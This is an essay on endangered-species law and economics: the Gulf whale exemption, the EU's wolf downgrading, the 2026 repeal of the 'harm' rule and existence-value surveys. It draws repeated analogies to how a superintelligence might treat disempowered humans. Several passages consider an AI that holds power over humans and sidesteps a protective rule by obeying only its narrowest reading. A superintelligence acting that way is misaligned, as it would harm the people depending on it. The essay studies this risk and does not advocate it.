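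Rice's whale may also lose its place on the list. In May 2026 the government asked for comments on whether to reconsider the listing. Blackmon's *How A Whale’s ESA Listing Became An Energy Battleground*, a newsletter sympathetic to the industry, summarises the case that five oil and gas associations made in July. They object that the evidence for a separate species rests on one study of mitochondrial DNA, the small part of the genome that animals inherit from their mothers. Reclassifying the 51 whales as a subspecies would not make them any less rare. As with the snail darter, it may also make little legal difference, since officials first listed the whale in 2019 as a subspecies of the more widespread Bryde's whale.

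### Europe's test, and its wolves

The European Union has an override with stricter conditions. Article 6(4) of its 1992 Habitats Directive applies when a project would damage a protected site. The government may allow the project only if there is no alternative and the project is required for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be economic. It must then compensate for the damage, usually by creating or restoring similar habitat elsewhere. For the rarest habitats and species, fewer reasons are acceptable unless the European Commission has given its opinion.

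The directive has no equivalent of Section 7(j), under which one minister's finding removes all the other conditions. Public safety can count as an overriding interest, but the government must still show that it has no alternative and compensate for the damage. The Gulf exemption would probably have failed the no-alternative test. The comparison is imperfect, since Article 6(4) protects sites while Section 7 protects species wherever they live. It's also hard to see what could compensate for the loss of a whale species' only habitat.

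In practice, projects go ahead under Article 6(4) fairly often. In 2000 the Commission accepted Germany's case for filling in part of the Mühlenberger Loch, a protected tidal bay near Hamburg, so that Airbus could enlarge a factory. Since 2023 EU law has required governments to presume that renewable energy projects serve an overriding public interest.

The EU has also weakened its legal protection of wolves. In 2025 the European Parliament and the member states moved the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected", which makes it much easier for governments to allow hunting. The member states have more than 20,000 wolves, many in places where people had once exterminated them. The Commission estimated in 2023 that wolves kill about 65,500 farm animals a year, mostly sheep, and that the sheep they kill are 0.065% of the EU's total. Wolves have also killed a pony belonging to the Commission's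 president, Ursula von der Leyen.

The wolf's case differs from the darter's and the whale's because the wolf is nowhere near extinction and governments must still keep its numbers at a healthy level. Conservation law is partly meant to relax the rules when an animal recovers, as the Americans did for the snail darter. But the wolf hadn't recovered everywhere, and governments' own latest assessments had rated its condition as unfavourable in most of the EU's natural regions. The directive had protected wolves while they were rare and far from most farms, and lawmakers relaxed it once the animals became a nuisance.

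### Who decided, and at what price

Legislators lifted the protection of the snail darter and the wolf by amending rules that they or their predecessors had made. One cabinet member's finding was enough to lift the whale's. Notice & Comment, a blog run by the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the executive had taken on a role that usually belongs to Congress. The Supreme Court's ruling gave the darter about as strong a protection as the law offers, but it lasted only until Congress passed a spending bill.

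The cost of keeping the promise to protect an animal was not clearly ruinous in any of these cases. The government's own economists calculated that abandoning Tellico would have saved money. The measures for Rice's whale were cheap compared with the value of the oil, and European governments could have paid for fences and dead sheep. In each case, a fairly small group had a lot to gain from the override. TVA and Tennessee's politicians badly wanted their dam, and most people who were glad the darter existed would not have changed their vote over it.

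This is some evidence against the hope, expressed in *permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, that a stronger party will spare a weaker one because doing so takes so little. These animals lost protection when someone influential objected, even though protecting them would have required few resources. On the other hand, agencies completed tens of thousands of consultations without an override. An AI-empowered elite would probably contain factions like TVA and the oil companies, but a single superintelligence might not, in which case its decision could depend more on the resources actually required.

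The animals could not object to any of this, and depended on people who objected for reasons of their own. The darter's allies included farmers who wanted to keep their land and anglers who wanted a river to fish. Humans could argue their own case against an AI, but this would be an advantage only if the AI kept a court open and obeyed it. Rice's whale has had skilled lawyers on its side for years, but when the Fifth Circuit hears the case in January, the parties will be the oil interests, their lobby and the government.

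## Whether destroying habitat counts as harm in US law

The fight over Rice's whale was mostly about Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act, which binds federal agencies. Section 9 forbids anyone, including a farmer who needs no federal permit, to "take" an endangered animal. Americans have argued for about fifty years over whether this covers only acts aimed at an animal or also incidental harm, such as when a farmer cuts down the tree a bird nests in.

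### One verb among ten

Congress defined "take" as "to harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect", or to attempt any of these. It didn't define the ten verbs. Most of them suggest hunting or trapping, but "harm" is more general. In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service issued a regulation that defined harm to include damage to an animal's surroundings.

The Fish and Wildlife Service narrowed its definition of harm in 1981 because people could have read the first version as banning habitat changes that injured no animals. The new definition was "an act which actually kills or injures wildlife". This could include "significant habitat modification or degradation" only if it killed or injured animals by seriously disrupting their breeding, feeding or sheltering. The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a similar definition in 1999, according to the Federal Register's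 *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026).

The regulation protected habitat only when destroying it would kill or injure actual animals, and anyone who sued had to show that it would. A rancher could therefore plough up prairie that a listed bird had already abandoned.

An early case from Hawaii shows that a take need not resemble hunting. The state had nothing against the palila, an endangered songbird, but it kept wild sheep and goats on Mauna Kea for hunters to shoot. These animals ate the seedlings of the mamane tree, which the palila depends on for food and nest sites. A federal judge ruled in 1979 that keeping the herds there was a take of palila, and an appeals court agreed in 1981.

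### What a landowner got from a permit

In 1982 Congress created a permit for take that is a side effect of a lawful activity and not its purpose. To get this *incidental take permit*, a landowner has to submit a conservation plan with an estimate of the effect on the species, the measures for reducing and offsetting it, the source of funding, and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The Service can then let the project proceed if the project won't appreciably reduce the species' chance of surviving and recovering in the wild.

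Few people who develop land intend to kill a listed species, and the animals that die as a result of development are hard to count. Holland & Knight's *"Harm" Redefined* (2025) explains that officials therefore used the amount of habitat lost as a stand-in for the amount of take.

Loggers in the Pacific Northwest needed these permits because of the northern spotted owl, which the Service listed as threatened in 1990. In 1992 the Simpson Timber Company got one of the first, for roughly 380,000 acres of forest in northern California. It allowed the company to displace up to 50 pairs of owls over ten years without fear of prosecution. In return, Simpson agreed not to log 39 patches of forest, which covered about 13,000 acres, or 3 or 4% of its land. It also agreed to look for nests before cutting elsewhere and to leave any it found alone until the young owls had flown.

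Under later regulations, the government also promised not to demand more from permit holders if conditions changed. Permits were also useful outside forestry. In 2025, BNSF Railway received one for a nearly 200-mile stretch through grizzly bear habitat, according to the Flathead Beacon's *Federal Memo Would Exempt Accidental Killings from Endangered Species Act* (2026).

A company that went ahead without a permit could face a lawsuit from almost anyone, because the Act lets private citizens enforce it. In 2022 a federal judge in Oregon barred Scott Timber from clear-cutting 49 acres used by marbled murrelets, seabirds that nest in old trees. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2024.

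### Babbitt v. Sweet Home

In the early 1990s a group of small landowners, logging companies and timber families challenged the definition of harm, saying that protecting the spotted owl and the red-cockaded woodpecker had cost them income. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). They had argued that habitat change could never count as harm, rather than that the Service had misapplied the rule to a particular forest, so they had to show that their claim held in every case.

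Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that in ordinary English people can harm something indirectly, and that if "harm" meant only a direct attack, it would add nothing to the other verbs in the list. He also relied on the 1982 permits for incidental taking. Someone who sets out to shoot an owl can't sensibly ask for permission to take it incidentally, so Congress must have believed that Section 9 already covered side effects. Stevens added that on the challengers' reading, people could drain a pond even if they knew this would wipe out a listed species. He concluded that the Service's definition was reasonable, without deciding whether the Act required it.

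Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined the majority on the understanding that the rule applied only if identifiable animals were injured and the landowner could have foreseen the injury.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He wrote that in hunting law, to take a wild animal has always meant to kill or capture it. He then applied an old rule of interpretation, that the words around an unclear word help fix its meaning. Because the other nine verbs all fit the hunting sense, he argued, "harm" should also mean an act "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal".

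Scalia found support elsewhere in the Act. It bans the possession and sale of illegally taken animals, which makes sense for a trapped falcon but not for an owl that dies because a logger cut down its wood. Congress had dealt with habitat explicitly in Section 7, which restricts federal agencies, and Section 5, which lets the government buy land. He thought it unlikely that Congress had also regulated private land through one general verb. He answered the argument about permits by pointing out that a crew fishing for an unprotected kind of salmon will sometimes catch a protected one. He also thought the rule unfair to "the simplest farmer who finds his land conscripted to national zoological use".

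Both sides can find support in the drafting history. An early Senate bill listed habitat destruction as a form of taking. A committee removed that language, but senators later added the word "harm" on the floor.

Scalia gives the better account of the word "take", but Stevens is more convincing on the permits. The fishing crew in Scalia's example is at least trying to catch fish. But Congress modeled the permit provision on a plan for San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, where developers were trying to build houses on the habitat of the mission blue butterfly, not to catch anything.

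### The end of deference

*Sweet Home* rested partly on a doctrine from *Chevron*, a 1984 case. If a statute was unclear, judges had to accept a reasonable reading by the agency in charge, even if they would have read it differently. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best.

This did not automatically undo *Sweet Home*, because the Court wrote in *Loper Bright* that its earlier rulings based on *Chevron* still stood. The Trump administration argues that *Sweet Home* established only that the definition was permissible, so the agencies could still abandon it if they decided another reading was better. O'Connor had written in 1995 that nothing in the decision stopped the Service from narrowing its own rule.

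Opponents reply that Stevens relied mainly on the Act's text and purpose, and would have reached the same result without *Chevron*. The end of deference also weakens the agencies' position, since judges no longer have to accept the new reading just because it is reasonable.

### The 2026 repeal

The two wildlife agencies proposed the repeal in April 2025 and received about 358,000 comments in 30 days. They published the final rule on 14 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 September. It deleted both definitions of harm without replacing them. The agencies adopted Scalia's dissent as the "single, best meaning" of the Act, and concluded that the old definitions had turned a ban on killing and capturing animals into a system for controlling land use.

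On the day the repeal took effect, both agencies sent their staff memos that went further. According to National Law Review's *Repeal of the “Harm” Definition and New Service Memos*, the memos apply Scalia's test to every kind of take, including killing. KUNC's *Trump administration seeks to make only intentional killing of endangered animals illegal* (2026) quotes examples from the Fish and Wildlife Service's memo, signed by the agency's director, Brian Nesvik. Under the memo, accidentally hitting a whale with a ship isn't a take, because nobody steered the ship at the whale. A logger who fells a tree full of roosting bats hasn't taken the bats unless the logger felled it in order to kill or catch them. Common Dreams' *Trump Threatens 50 Years of Wildlife Protection With One Memo*, an opinion piece by opponents, adds the case of a bulldozer that crushes an owl while clearing land for a road.

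The memos are harder to reconcile with the Act's wording than the repeal is. "Harm" is vague, but "kill" does not usually imply intent, since people commonly say that a driver killed a deer without meaning that the driver aimed at it. The memos also seem to conflict with the Interior Department's announcement in July that acts which directly injure or kill listed wildlife would remain illegal. When the Flathead Beacon asked about this, the department referred the newspaper to the announcement and the rule.

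The memos remove much of the same protection for Rice's whale as the Gulf exemption does. If a court struck down the exemption, the agencies would still not count a whale killed by a passing ship as a take.

Hunting and trapping listed animals remain illegal, and federal agencies still have their Section 7 duties. The government can still buy land, and states can still enforce their own stricter laws. Existing permits remain valid, though the agencies acknowledge that some holders may give them up to stop paying for habitat work. New applicants no longer have to describe what they will do to habitat or how they will make up for it.

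Much of what remains depends on *critical habitat*, the land that officials designate as essential to a species and can later redraw. In its last week in office in January 2021, the first Trump administration cut the spotted owl's critical habitat from about 9.6 million acres to 6.1 million. The Service's leading owl expert had warned that the bird would probably go extinct if companies logged the excluded land as they hoped to, according to E&E News' *Internal doc*. The Biden administration later reversed most of the cut. Even a large designation doesn't restrict a private owner whose project involves no federal agency.

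### The fish and the pond

Critics of the repeal argue that the agencies are treating similar acts differently. They compare someone who spears and eats the last fish of a listed species with someone who fills in the pond where the last fish of another species live, to make room for a garage. Both species are extinct, and both people could have foreseen this. Under the agencies' new reading, the first person has committed a crime, while the second has broken the Act only if the work needed something like a federal permit.

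Under the memos, filling in the pond would apparently have been a take if the second person had done it because he hated the fish and wanted them dead. The agencies' reading therefore prohibits destroying habitat out of malice but permits it out of indifference, so it would not protect the marsh birds from the maize grower.

Critics also point out that one of the Act's stated purposes is to conserve the ecosystems that endangered species depend on. A ban on shooting does little for many species if they have no habitat. KMUW's *Conservationists sound the alarm on Trump’s Endangered Species Act changes* (2026) describes the Attwater's prairie chicken, which numbered about a million in the 1900s and now numbers about 200. Less than 1% of its prairie is left. Breeders in Oklahoma are raising more of the birds, but they can be released only if enough prairie is preserved.

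The agencies don't deny that habitat loss is a serious threat, but they argue that Congress chose other ways to deal with it, and that officials can't enforce a rule Congress didn't write just because it is useful. Spearing an animal and filling in its pond have the same result, but a legislature can reasonably ban the first and prevent the second by buying the pond. Burgum, the interior secretary, argues that the old definition turned routine activity into a "regulatory trap". Scalia gave the example of a farmer whose ploughing washes silt into a river, where it lowers the oxygen and stops protected fish from breeding. O'Connor's limits would excuse that farmer if he couldn't have foreseen the result, but he might have to go to court to find out whether they applied to him.

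The best evidence against the old rule is that it sometimes led landowners to destroy habitat. A 2003 study of North Carolina forest plots by the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that owners near red-cockaded woodpeckers, which nest in old pines, were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, than owners farther away. An owner who cut pines before they were old enough for woodpeckers would not need a permit. The rule also kept other forest standing, so the study doesn't show that the rule did more harm than good. But paying owners to leave old trees would probably have been better for the woodpeckers.

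The agencies suggest something similar when they point to land purchases and voluntary agreements. But the repeal came with no new money for either, and landowners have less reason to sign an agreement once the law no longer restricts what they do.

### Seven lawsuits

Environmental groups, Native American tribes and 21 state attorneys general have challenged the repeal in seven lawsuits. Three are in northern California, three in western Washington and one in South Carolina, according to Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule*. The Swinomish and the Squaxin Island Tribe argue that damage to rivers and streams is the main reason Puget Sound has lost so many salmon, and that the repeal will injure their members, according to NPR's *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change* (2026). Price's *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports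 that former directors of the wildlife agencies, from both parties, have condemned the changes in a letter.

On 7 October the Justice Department asked for judgment without a trial in the four cases in California and South Carolina, and asked the courts to rule quickly. It argues that the Act makes it illegal to *take* an animal, not to harm one, so "harm" can only describe one way of taking it (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*). The suits were still pending in late October. Mondaq's *NMFS Issues "Harm" Recission Guidance* reports that the plaintiffs in one of the Seattle cases have added claims against the agencies' new reading of *take*.

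If the challengers win any of the seven cases, the court could restore the old definition. Meanwhile, the agencies may tell a company that it doesn't need a permit, but private groups can still sue the company, and judges don't have to agree with the agencies. A later administration could also return to the old reading. National Law Review therefore expects some companies to keep applying for permits that the agencies no longer think they need, if the agencies will still issue them.

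### What it costs to leave an animal its home

The landowners in Sweet Home wanted to sell their timber, not shoot owls, so a ban on shooting owls would have cost them almost nothing. Letting the owls stay meant leaving valuable trees standing for as long as the owls used them. A ban on displacement costs people more than a ban on killing because they lose every other use of the land, rather than only what they would have gained by killing. This cost rises when they find a better use for the land.

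The agencies estimate that the repeal will save between $361 million and $521 million a year, depending on the discount rate, mostly because fewer people will have to write and carry out conservation plans. That is about $1 to $1.50 per American each year. The estimate doesn't include the losses of owners who left their land alone instead of applying for a permit. The bigger problem is that the old rule placed these costs on whoever owned the habitat. A family with one woodlot might lose much of what it owned, whereas taxpayers would hardly notice the costs if they were shared among all of them.

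Some commenters asked the agencies to weigh these savings against the value people place on the species' existence. The agencies answered that other parts of the Act would still protect habitat, and did not estimate what Americans would pay to keep the animals. Companies that restore habitat for permit holders, along with their supporters, estimated that investors had already spent about $483 million on habitat for species. The agencies called the companies' income "regulatory rents" and gave it little or no weight because they believed the law had never authorised the rule that created the business.

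People can therefore ban cruelty and killing, and sincerely keep the ban, without protecting animals from displacement. A rule for how a superintelligence treats humans could have the same gap. If the rule forbade only acts aimed at particular people, the system could obey it while covering their farmland with solar panels. To protect them, the rule would also have to reserve the land, water and energy they depend on, and the system would have much more to gain from evading that requirement than from evading the ban on targeted acts.

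## Which species existence value protects

The agencies that repealed the definition of harm didn't estimate what Americans would pay to keep the affected species, but economists have tried for decades to measure existence value with surveys. Their results, along with records of actual spending, give some idea of which animals people will pay to keep despite having no use for them, and how much they will pay.

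### Krutilla's argument

People who wanted to protect wildlife once felt they had to show that it had economic value. In *A Sand County Almanac*, Aldo Leopold recalled ornithologists defending songbirds with shaky evidence that insects would overrun everyone without them, and wrote that the evidence "had to be economic in order to be valid" (quoted in Banzhaf 2017).

John Krutilla's 1967 essay made this kind of story unnecessary by widening what counts as economic. If a person would pay to keep a canyon undammed, damming it is a loss to that person, even if they would never have gone there. Krutilla was thinking of people like the members of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, who would feel poorer if a species disappeared. Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017) notes that most economists now remember the essay for its list of reasons why people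 value nature.

Krutilla also predicted in the essay that leaving wild places alone would become more valuable relative to developing them. Engineers keep finding substitutes for scarce raw materials, so he thought the old worry about running out of them might be outdated. But nobody can manufacture another Grand Canyon or bring back an extinct bird. As technology makes ordinary goods cheaper, the supply of wild places stays the same or shrinks.

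Krutilla was writing about people who already cared about wild places, though. Growing wealth would make them willing to pay more, but it would not affect someone who put no value on wild places.

### Pricing the Exxon Valdez spill

Someone who enjoys knowing that sea otters exist doesn't buy a ticket or leave any other trace in a market, so economists rely on surveys. The best-known one followed an oil spill. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The state expected to sue for what the public had lost, and hired economists to estimate it. They describe their method in Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. ("Passive use value" is the term many economists now prefer for existence value.)

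The team spent 18 months writing and testing the questionnaire, using six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers visited a random sample of American homes, and about 75% of the eligible households took part. Each interview lasted around 40 minutes. The interviewer described the Sound and the damage, using maps and photographs but no pictures of oiled birds, which might have raised the answers. The interviewer then described a plan to prevent another such spill over the next ten years by having two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the Sound.

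Respondents voted for or against the plan at a stated price, which their household would pay once, in tax. Beforehand, interviewers read out some good reasons for voting no, such as having better uses for the money. The price varied at random between households:

| Price to the household | Voted for the plan |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

Everyone then voted again at a second price, higher if they had said yes and lower if they had said no. If a household accepted $30 but refused $60, the most it would pay was presumably somewhere in between. Carson and colleagues fitted a curve to these ranges and estimated that the median household would pay about $30. Multiplying that by the country's roughly 91 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion.

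This figure was cautious because it was based on the median. A population's total willingness to pay is the average multiplied by the number of households, and the average was well above the median because some households would have paid a great deal. The lowest average consistent with the votes would have given $4.9 billion. On the other hand, people tend to promise more than they pay. A foreword to the 2010 edition of a rival study, discussed below, cites a review of 28 experiments in which hypothetical payments exceeded real ones by a median of 35%. Correcting for an error of that size would still leave existence value far above the losses to people who used the Sound for recreation. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, puts those losses at about $4 million, citing other economists.

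The $2.8 billion is what respondents would pay to prevent temporary damage to a beautiful place, not to save a species. Interviewers told them that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but that no Alaskan bird species was at risk of extinction and the populations would recover within three to five years. Their votes don't show how much of the money was for the birds.

Alaska could hope to claim such losses because of *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court ruling four months after the spill. The Interior Department's rules for calculating pollution damages had let officials count existence value only where they couldn't measure any use value. The court ruled that the public could recover lost existence value as well as lost use value, and that the department had no good reason to rank surveys last among the ways of measuring it. The judges wrote that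 the market does not fully capture the value of natural resources, "from the bald eagle to the blue whale and snail darter".

Exxon settled in 1991, before any court had tested the survey. It paid $1 billion for damage to natural resources, on top of more than $2 billion it spent responding to the spill and restoring the area. The total is close to the survey's estimate, but this is weak evidence that the estimate was right, since both sides had other reasons to avoid a trial. The Coast Guard adopted an escort plan very similar to the survey's, and an escort ship later pushed away a tanker that was about 100 feet from hitting rocks.

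### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon funded research on these surveys, including an experiment that critics have cited ever since. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta about wild ducks and other waterfowl that died after landing in waste-oil ponds. The ponds were in the south-western United States, so few of the shoppers would ever see the birds. Pond owners could prevent the deaths by installing wire netting and would pass the cost on to consumers through higher prices. The researchers asked each shopper for the most their household would agree to pay each year.

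Each shopper received one of three versions, which differed only in the number of birds that the netting would save:

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the average offers could easily be due to chance. William Desvousges later wrote that this surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion experiment on oil spills also went badly, because shoppers' answers depended on how the team asked the question. Only 3% offered $1,000 or more when asked to name the most they would pay, but 34% of a different group said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000.

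The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch explained results like these by arguing that people answering such surveys are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which costs about the same whether the cause is large or small. On this view, the $80 pays for the feeling of having done something for birds.

Economists who use these surveys mostly blame the questionnaires. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argues that respondents who get a vague description may treat a few birds as a symbol of all wildlife, or may doubt that the programme would deliver what it promises. The Atlanta questionnaire also gave the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl, so shoppers who paid attention to these shares would have seen little difference.

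Carson cites more than 30 other tests that compared separate groups of respondents, and argues that good design can generally avoid the problem. He also rechecked a famous claim by Kahneman that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than those in one small part of the province. Carson found from Kahneman's own graph that they would pay about 50% more.

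A government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reviewed the dispute in 1993. It concluded that well-run surveys could give a court a starting point for setting damages, but that a survey would be unreliable if its answers didn't vary adequately with the size of the harm. Economists were still arguing over what "adequately" meant when Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) wrote *On the adequacy of scope test results*.

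Carson is right that the Atlanta experiment is weak evidence about the best surveys. But the test he defends is lenient, because economic theory predicts only that people will pay more for more of something they want, not how much more. A survey could pass if people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $120 to save 200,000, although the offer per bird would be less than a sixtieth as large for the bigger group.

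The shoppers may have had a coherent preference. If they simply wanted wild ducks to exist, losing 200,000 of 8.5 million birds a year would matter little more to them than losing 2,000, provided the population could replace them. But that preference gives an individual duck almost no protection until ducks become rare. A power that valued humans in the same way would want some of them to survive, but might regard the deaths of most of the others as a fairly minor loss.

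### Who has to be hurt

American courts also protect animals partly by recognizing the interests of people who enjoy seeing them. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs *standing*, which requires an injury to the plaintiff. In the late 1960s, Disney planned a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Sierra Club sued to stop it. The club based its standing on its long record of defending such places and chose not to claim that its members hiked there.

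The Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against the club in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972). The majority agreed that spoiling a landscape can injure people even if it costs them no money. But it held that the person suing must be "himself among the injured", and nobody in the case had claimed to be. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, would have let people sue in the name of the valley. The club amended its complaint to mention members who visited, and the project stalled. Congress added Mineral King to Sequoia National Park in 1978.

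Twenty years later, in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court applied the same idea to endangered species abroad. The government had decided that Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act did not cover American-funded projects in other countries. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife said this would hurt them because one hoped to return to Egypt to see the Nile crocodile and the other hoped to return to Sri Lanka to see its elephants and leopards.

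Justice Scalia wrote that wanting to observe an animal, even for purely aesthetic reasons, is an interest that courts protect. But the two women's hope of going back "some day" was not enough without definite plans. He also rejected the argument that anyone who studies or enjoys seeing an endangered animal can sue over harm to it anywhere in the world. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but conceded that it might seem trivial to make the women buy plane tickets before suing.

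Under these rules, someone who has booked a whale-watching trip could probably sue over a threat to the whales, but a donor who never intends to see one could not, however much the whales' existence matters to that person. The *Ohio* ruling lets governments collect money for lost existence value after a spill, but people who hold only that value can't sue on that basis themselves. An animal is therefore easier to defend in court if it lives somewhere people visit.

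The animal itself has even less chance in court. In 1988 an appeals court wrote that the palila, a Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". In 2004, in a suit brought in the name of the world's whales and dolphins, the same court said that the remark had no legal force. It added that Congress could let animals sue but had not done so in the Endangered Species Act.

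### Where the money goes

Conservation budgets show which species people actually spend money to protect. "Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation", a 1996 paper by the Harvard economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman, examined American federal and state spending on listed species. An animal's size, and whether it was a mammal or a bird, explained its funding better than its risk of extinction or how distinctive it was. After the two economists controlled for other factors, species in greater danger tended to get less money.

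Some of the differences in conservation funding between species may be reasonable. Large animals need a lot of land, so protecting them costs more, and money can do little for a species that is nearly gone. But popularity itself also seems to matter. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites research by Bellon, who found that a species' popularity on the internet affected its funding from US agencies more than the government's own priority ranking did.

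The pattern is much the same internationally. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) covers about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years. The projects came from 37 governments and charities and received $1.93 billion in total, according to Asian Scientist's *Charisma Counts In Biodiversity Conservation* (2025).

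Butler Nature's *The bias in saving nature* (2025) reports that vertebrates received 83% of conservation funding. Mammals and birds took 85% of the vertebr
 share and amphibians 2.8%, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. Yet amphibians are the most threatened group of vertebrates, with about 41% of species at risk of extinction according to the 2023 Global Amphibian Assessment. Butler Nature reports that amphibians received 2.5% of recent funding and that their share is falling. Large mammals such as elephants and rhinoceroses make up a third of the mammal species considered, but received 86% of mammal funding. More than a thousand reptile species are threatened, yet seven species of sea turtle received 87% of reptile funding, according to Focusing on Wildlife's *Most Conservation Funding Goes to Large, ‘Charismatic’ Vertebrates*.

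Nearly a third of the money went to species that were not threatened, while almost 94% of threatened species received nothing. The second figure probably overstates the neglect, because the team could count only the projects in its records, and protecting a forest helps many species that aren't named in any project. But *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity*, which uses different data, also finds that conservation work is absent or clearly insufficient for 58% of threatened land species. Some of those species may have been missing from the databases rather than neglected, and the study could not determine how many.

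Together, the 14,600 projects received an average of about $77 million a year. In 2024 the US government spent twice that on wild horses and burros, which it keeps as symbols of the West, though neither species is in danger of extinction. The comparison is a little unfair, because Guénard and colleagues covered only part of the world's conservation spending, and American agencies alone report spending more than a billion dollars a year on listed species. Still, the spending on horses shows that people will pay much more for an animal they already love.

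People may favour large mammals partly because large mammals resemble people. If so, we can't use this bias to predict which creatures a very different kind of mind would find appealing. More generally, which species get protected can depend more on the observer's taste than on the species' need.

### Shooting one owl to save another

The northern spotted owl has received far more public money than most species, but it is still declining, and the barred owl is now one of the main causes. The barred owl, a larger and more aggressive relative from eastern North America, spread west during the twentieth century. Settlers probably helped it spread by planting trees on the Great Plains and putting out the fires that had kept the plains open. Barred owls compete with spotted owls for food and drive them out of their territories.

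In a study published in 2021, the wildlife biologist David Wiens and colleagues tested whether killing barred owls would help spotted owls. They removed about 2,500 barred owls from parts of five study areas in Washington, Oregon and California. The number of spotted owls fell by 0.2% a year where they removed barred owls, and by 12.1% a year in comparable areas where they didn't.

In 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that would let trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. The plan may save the spotted owl from extinction, and barred owls would remain common because the shooters would kill less than half a percent of them each year. People who care only that both species exist should therefore find the plan easy to accept.

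The plan is hard to justify if each owl counts equally. It would kill hundreds of thousands of barred owls to protect the few thousand northern spotted owls that are left, and a barred owl presumably suffers as much from a badly aimed shot as a spotted owl would. Animal-welfare groups make this objection, and also doubt that the plan will work, since other barred owls will fly in to replace the dead ones. Supporters reply that people helped cause the invasion, and that the spotted owl's extinction would be permanent.

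Two sets of animal-welfare groups sued to stop the plan. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a resolution to cancel it, which the Senate rejected 72 to 25 in October 2025. Some of the plan's support came from the timber industry, because federal logging plans in western Oregon relied on barred owl control to make up for the harm logging does to spotted owls.

The Senate vote left the plan in force, with the lawsuits still unresolved. The plan permits the killing but does not require or fund it, and the government had cancelled some grants for removing barred owls in California earlier that year. People may therefore shoot far fewer than 450,000 owls.

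Barred owls are treated as expendable for the sake of a rarer bird, because their species is secure and they have fewer admirers than mustangs. But the government feeds captured mustangs for life, because Americans care about individual horses.

### Species that nobody could sell

The best argument for relying on existence value is that some species would almost certainly be extinct without it. The California condor is a huge vulture, and nobody makes much money from it. By 1982 only about 22 were left. Biologists caught the last wild ones in 1987, which brought the captive flock to 27, and started a breeding programme that has cost tens of millions of dollars. More than 500 condors are alive today, and most live in the wild. They still need help, because many get lead poisoning from fragments of hunters' bullets in the carcasses they eat.

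During this rescue, vets treated the captured condors for parasites, and nobody has since found the condor louse, which lived on no other bird. That dependence made the louse at least as endangered as the condor, but few people would have paid to save it.

The record of the Endangered Species Act as a whole is harder to judge, because neither the survival rate nor the recovery rate of listed species is a good measure of it. Defenders of the law often point out that more than 99% of listed species have avoided extinction, but many of those would have survived for several decades without it. Only a few per cent have recovered enough to leave the list, as critics point out, but officials usually list a species only after its numbers have become very low.

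In "Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act" (2019), Noah Greenwald and colleagues estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. They took the number of listed species, assumed a rate at which such species would have died out without protection, and subtracted the losses that occurred anyway. Other researchers had earlier used a similar method and estimated 227. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed rate, which nobody can observe. Several of the 2019 paper's authors also worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for the Act. The true number could be much lower, though the condor is at least one species that the Act saved.

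In a 2007 study, the economists Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina compared species listed under the US Endangered Species Act with similar unlisted species. The listed species that received substantial government money tended to do better than their matches. Those that received little did no better, and may have done worse, perhaps because some landowners cleared habitat to avoid the restrictions. Since the money tends to go to larger, more appealing species, a plain species can be listed for decades without benefiting much.

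The law still does more for plain-looking species than donors do. Plants make up more than half of the American endangered species list, and many of the animals on it are mussels, snails and insects. These species get little of the money, but the duty to consult covers them too. Someone who would never give $20 to save a freshwater mussel may vote for a politician who promises that no species will go extinct, and a law has to cover the mussel to fulfill that promise.

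## A superintelligence with no use for humans

If premise 3 is right, humans will have nothing that a superintelligence needs, and will depend on it much as the condor depended on the people who admired it.

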